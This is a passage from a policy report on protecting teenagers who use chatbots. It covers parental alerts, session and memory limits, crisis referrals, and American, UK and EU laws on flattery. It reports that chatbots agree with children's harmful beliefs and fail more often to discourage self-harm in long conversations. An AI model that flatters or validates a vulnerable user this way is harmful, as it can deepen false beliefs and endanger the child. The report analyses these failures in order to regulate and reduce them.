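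Alerting parents could save the life of a suicidal teenager whose parents have no idea, but it could endanger one who wants to die because of a parent's behavior. Even if no alert is ever sent, the possibility of one may stop that teenager from writing anything. The best evidence for this concern comes from research on medical confidentiality. In a 1997 experiment by Carol Ford and colleagues, 562 Californian high school students listened to a recording of a medical appointment. Of those who heard the doctor promise confidentiality, 47% said they would be willing to disclose sensitive information, compared with 39% of those who heard no promise, and 67% said they would be willing to come back, compared with 53%. These were stated intentions, and teenagers may expect less privacy from a company than from a doctor, but the prospect of an alert would probably deter some of them.

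California's legislators tried to account for abusive homes in Adam's Law, which is named after Adam Raine and reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026). When a company finds a credible and imminent threat of suicide or self-harm, it must either notify a linked parent or give the child a direct connection to a crisis line. It may notify the parent only if that does not risk serious harm to the child. A company can choose the crisis line at this stage, although news reports have described the parental alert as compulsory.

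Three other provisions could still deter an abused child from confiding in a chatbot. The company must warn children with linked accounts that a parent may hear of anything suggesting a risk to their "safety or well-being", which is much broader than suicide. A girl who reads that could reasonably expect a message about her father to reach him. If the company knows that a child has seriously harmed herself, it must tell a parent "if practicable", and that clause does not repeat the exception for dangerous parents. The law also preserves parents' existing rights to request a child's personal information, which may include her conversations.

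A better design would let the teenager choose, when the account is set up, which adult receives alerts, perhaps an aunt or a school nurse. That would take some control away from parents, and a teenager might name a friend who is no help. But it would let a child in danger at home have alerts sent to someone safe.

### Time limits and handing over to a person

Adam's Law will limit children to one hour in a single session and two hours a day unless a parent changes the settings. This may help, because in Moore and colleagues' replayed conversations, models failed to discourage self-harm more often when the conversation already contained hundreds of messages. But a break does not delete those messages, and the law lets users aged 16 or over reopen a stored conversation, so the chatbot would carry on from everything it had already agreed with. Starting a new conversation would do more to interrupt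 this pattern than returning to the old one after an hour. The clause on time limits also makes no exception for a child who is in crisis when the hour ends.

The law's rules on memory are more directly relevant to harmful beliefs. By default, a chatbot must not carry material from old conversations into new ones, so if a boy guesses on Monday that his friends have betrayed him, the chatbot cannot treat that guess as a stored fact on Thursday. The law exempts information needed to keep the child safe. New York's bill is stricter and bars a chatbot from using anything personal that a minor disclosed in an earlier session or more than 12 hours before. Read literally, the rule would make a chatbot ignore on Tuesday that a girl had mentioned suicide on Monday.

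Most companies and laws rely on a referral to a crisis line, though many people never call. In 2019, Adam Jaroszewski and colleagues reported a trial of a small addition to these referrals on Koko, a peer-support app. Users whose posts suggested a crisis saw a list of services, and some also answered a few questions about what might stop them from calling and read a reply to their concerns. That group was 23% more likely than those who saw only the list to say a few hours later that they had used a service. A chatbot could easily ask the same questions in its own words. But a referral works only if someone answers, so sending more teenagers to crisis lines means paying for more counsellors.

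### Ending open-ended chat

Character.AI went further than any other large service. In October 2025, facing lawsuits and pressure from regulators, it announced that it would stop under-18s from having open-ended chats with its characters. It first limited these chats to two hours a day, then ended them by 25 November. It offered under-18s interactive stories and other tools for making things with characters instead. The company filed for bankruptcy in October 2026. In December, it announced that a buyer had won its platform at auction, in a sale that excluded under-18s' accounts and data.

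A ban prevents a companion from agreeing with a child's worst beliefs, provided the age checks work. Its other effects are hard to predict. A teenager who loses a character she has talked to every night might turn to her friends, to a less careful app, or to nobody. No study seems to have surveyed users before and after the cut-off. The 2025 tests suggest that she would be somewhat safer in an emergency if she switched to a general-purpose assistant, since assistants recognised emergencies far more reliably than companions did, but an assistant would not protect her from ordinary sycophancy.

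Legislators have been wary of going as far. In 2025, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a bill that would have kept children from using companion chatbots that could foreseeably encourage self-harm or violence, according to the California Legislature's *AB 1064 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025). He feared it would amount to banning minors from the technology. That fear was reasonable, because no developer can promise that a language model will never produce a harmful reply.

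### Which laws deal with sycophancy

Most laws on children and chatbots do not address sycophancy. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, set the pattern by requiring companies to have a protocol for suicidal users, tell minors that they are talking to AI, and remind them to take a break every three hours. MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026) counts twelve American states with companion chatbot laws by the middle of 2026. Two later measures, in New York and California, do restrict flattery, but neither has taken effect.

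| Measure | Status in December 2026 | What it requires on flattery or agreement |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 243 | In force since January 2026 | Nothing |
| New York, law signed in October 2026 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | No "flattery or sycophancy" with minors |
| California, Adam's Law | Main duties start on 1 July 2027 | Reasonable measures against "excessive praise or flattery" of children |
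| UK, rules for under-18s | Planned, with the first regulations due in spring 2027 | Nothing announced |
| EU, AI Act | Ban on harmful manipulation in force since February 2025 | Nothing specific |

New York's law is the broader of the two. *Prohibition on Unsafe AI Companion Features for Minors* (New York State Senate, 2026) covers any generative system that holds a continuing conversation, except tools such as customer service bots, so it should apply to ChatGPT. Penalties can reach $25,000 per violation. But the law does not define sycophancy, a word that researchers use in several incompatible ways. A court could decide that it means only gushing praise, or that it also includes accepting a false premise. In *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (Levy, 2026), Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum asks "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and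 prohibited behavior begins".

The bill also bars unsolicited questions or remarks about a minor's emotions that go beyond a direct response to the prompt, which could discourage good replies. If a boy writes only that he should carry a knife, replying "anyone would be scared to walk home after that" might break the rule, although it is the sentence most likely to keep him listening. A cautious company might have its chatbot refuse to discuss the subject and give a phone number. The Business Council's *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)* objected more broadly to an earlier version, arguing that its definitions would in effect shut minors out of useful tools. The council represents employers who have an interest in making that argument, but the bill's wording gives it some force.

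The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026) analyses a June draft that defined "sycophantic" as validating a user's preferences or desires with the main purpose or effect of optimising engagement. Under the draft, a reply was "excessively" sycophantic if it was likely to undermine the user's autonomy or choices. Legislators dropped this definition, and the final law refers instead to praise or flattery "disproportionate to the context".

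In the case of the boy with the knife, "You're so brave and mature" would probably break the final rule, but "You're right, they've all turned on you" probably wouldn't, because it contains no praise. The draft might have covered the second reply, but it would have been difficult to prove that the chatbot agreed in order to keep him talking. Other parts of the law may cover the worst replies, since companies must take reasonable measures to stop chatbots from encouraging a child to hurt himself or others, or from discouraging him from telling an adult about a safety concern.

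The law also bars companion chatbots from trying to treat a child's mental health unless they are medical devices regulated by the Food and Drug Administration, which had authorised no such chatbot for mental health as of November. A therapy chatbot that fits the law's definition of a companion could therefore be barred from treating Californian children even if it had good trial results.

Lecher (2026) reports in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* that OpenAI supported Adam's Law. Trade associations led by the California Chamber of Commerce opposed the draft as too prescriptive, and a group representing startups said the costs would fall hardest on small companies. A large company can more easily afford the independent audits the law requires, which may help explain OpenAI's support.

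In September 2025, the Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta, Alphabet and Character.AI's owner, to explain how they protect minors. According to Moen, the Commission asked how they make money from engagement and how they test for harm before and after launch. The orders impose no rules, but the answers could provide information that outside researchers can't get, such as how often teenagers' conversations turn to self-harm. Attorneys general from 42 states have gone further in a letter to developers, where they treat sycophantic outputs as "dark patterns", a term for designs that undermine users' choices. If courts agree, existing consumer law might apply.

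British ministers have focused on usage time, sex and illegal content. According to MLex's *AI chatbots face mandatory breaks for UK users under 18* (2026), they have said chatbots must introduce breaks for under-18s. They also plan a minimum age of 18 for chatbots that simulate romantic or sexual relationships. Lewis Silkin's *UK government announces social media curfews and anti-addiction controls* (2026) adds that they are considering limits on mental health advice from chatbots. A broad limit would remove good advice along with bad and affect many of the teenagers who now use chatbots for support.

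Britain's main online safety law, the Online Safety Act, also does not cover standalone chatbots that neither search the internet nor let users share their replies, according to the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *Government seeks views to help plug gaps in laws for AI chatbots* (2026). On 8 December the government opened a consultation on how to close that gap for illegal content, such as encouragement of suicide. The change would not affect harmful replies that are legal, such as telling a girl that her friends secretly despise her.

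The EU's AI Act prohibits systems that manipulate people, or exploit weaknesses due to their age, in ways that distort their behaviour and cause significant harm. Since August 2026 it has also required companies to tell people when they are dealing with a machine. A prosecutor could try to treat extreme sycophancy towards a child as manipulation, but would have to connect it to serious harm, which has proved hard in the lawsuits over young people's deaths. In a non-binding resolution in November 2025, the European Parliament called for a minimum age of 16 for AI companions.

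Regulators could address sycophancy by requiring companies to run a published set of test conversations on teenage accounts and report how often the chatbot endorsed a false belief or doubted a true one. The set would include some conversations in which the user is right. Such a rule might not need to define sycophancy sentence by sentence. Adam's Law comes close by requiring risk assessments that describe how a company tested for harm. But it lets companies choose their own tests and keeps the audit reports confidential, so parents won't be able to compare chatbots.

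### "A human not a bot"

Jon Yates, who runs the Youth Endowment Fund, says children who are struggling with their mental health, especially those most at risk, "need a human not a bot". A trusted adult can notice that a boy has stopped eating, ring his school, or walk home with him. A chatbot can't do these things, however it is trained. The charity wants specialist care to come first, supported by activities such as sport and the arts, through which teenagers get to know adults. It also points to a programme that placed mental health workers, speech therapists and other specialists in schools for pupils who had left mainstream education, so that pupils didn't have to go and find them.

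Human help varies in quality too. The Youth Endowment Fund lists Multi-Systemic Therapy, an intensive programme for families, among treatments shown to reduce violence. But in a trial of 684 families in England, published in 2018, Peter Fonagy and colleagues found it no better than the usual services at keeping teenagers from being placed outside the home. Better evidence supports trauma-focused therapy for treating the beliefs that follow an assault, but each child needs many hours with a trained therapist.

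The human support Yates wants is often unavailable. Over half of the diagnosed teenagers in his charity's survey were getting no professional help, and training more therapists takes years. Restricting chatbots would not shorten the waiting lists. Making chatbots safer and hiring more therapists conflict only if a government treats a cheap chatbot as a reason not to hire anyone, which is a real temptation when waiting lists are long. Until more people are available, a boy who turns to a chatbot at two in the morning is better off if it argues against the knife than if it agrees with him.

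### Teaching teenagers to ask for the other side

Schools could teach teenagers to ask a chatbot what the other person might say, or what would make their own view wrong. A 1984 experiment gives some reason to think this could work. Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston showed mixed evidence on the death penalty to people with strong views about it. Telling them to be fair and unbiased made little difference, but asking whether they would have judged each study the same way if it had found the opposite made them much more even-handed. Specific questions seem to work better than general advice to be careful, which may also be why warning labels about sycophancy had so little effect.

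In 2026, Magda Dubois and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute found that models were more sycophantic when users stated an opinion than when they asked the same thing as a question. Rephrasing the statement as a question before the model answered reduced sycophancy more than telling the model not to be sycophantic. A girl who asks "Why might my friends have gone quiet?" should therefore get a more balanced answer than one who writes "My friends hate me". Companies could have the chatbot do this rephrasing automatically, so that users don't have to remember to do it.

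Lessons can change how teenagers judge information online. In a 2022 study by Sam Wineburg and colleagues, American high school students who had six lessons on checking a website by looking up what others say about it improved more than students who had their ordinary classes. But the students were calm and were judging strangers' websites in a test. No trial appears to have taught teenagers to ask a chatbot for the other side of an argument and then measured what they believed about their own quarrels.

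The method also has risks for victims of abuse. A girl whose stepfather hits her should not have to ask a chatbot for his point of view, and a lesson that told her to always ask could teach her to doubt herself. Teachers would need to present the method as a way to understand a quarrel or a friend's silence, with a clear exception for violence and abuse. Even then, the chatbot can only guess what the other person is thinking. If it suggests that a boy's friends went quiet because they didn't know what to say to him, he still has to ask one of them whether that is true.
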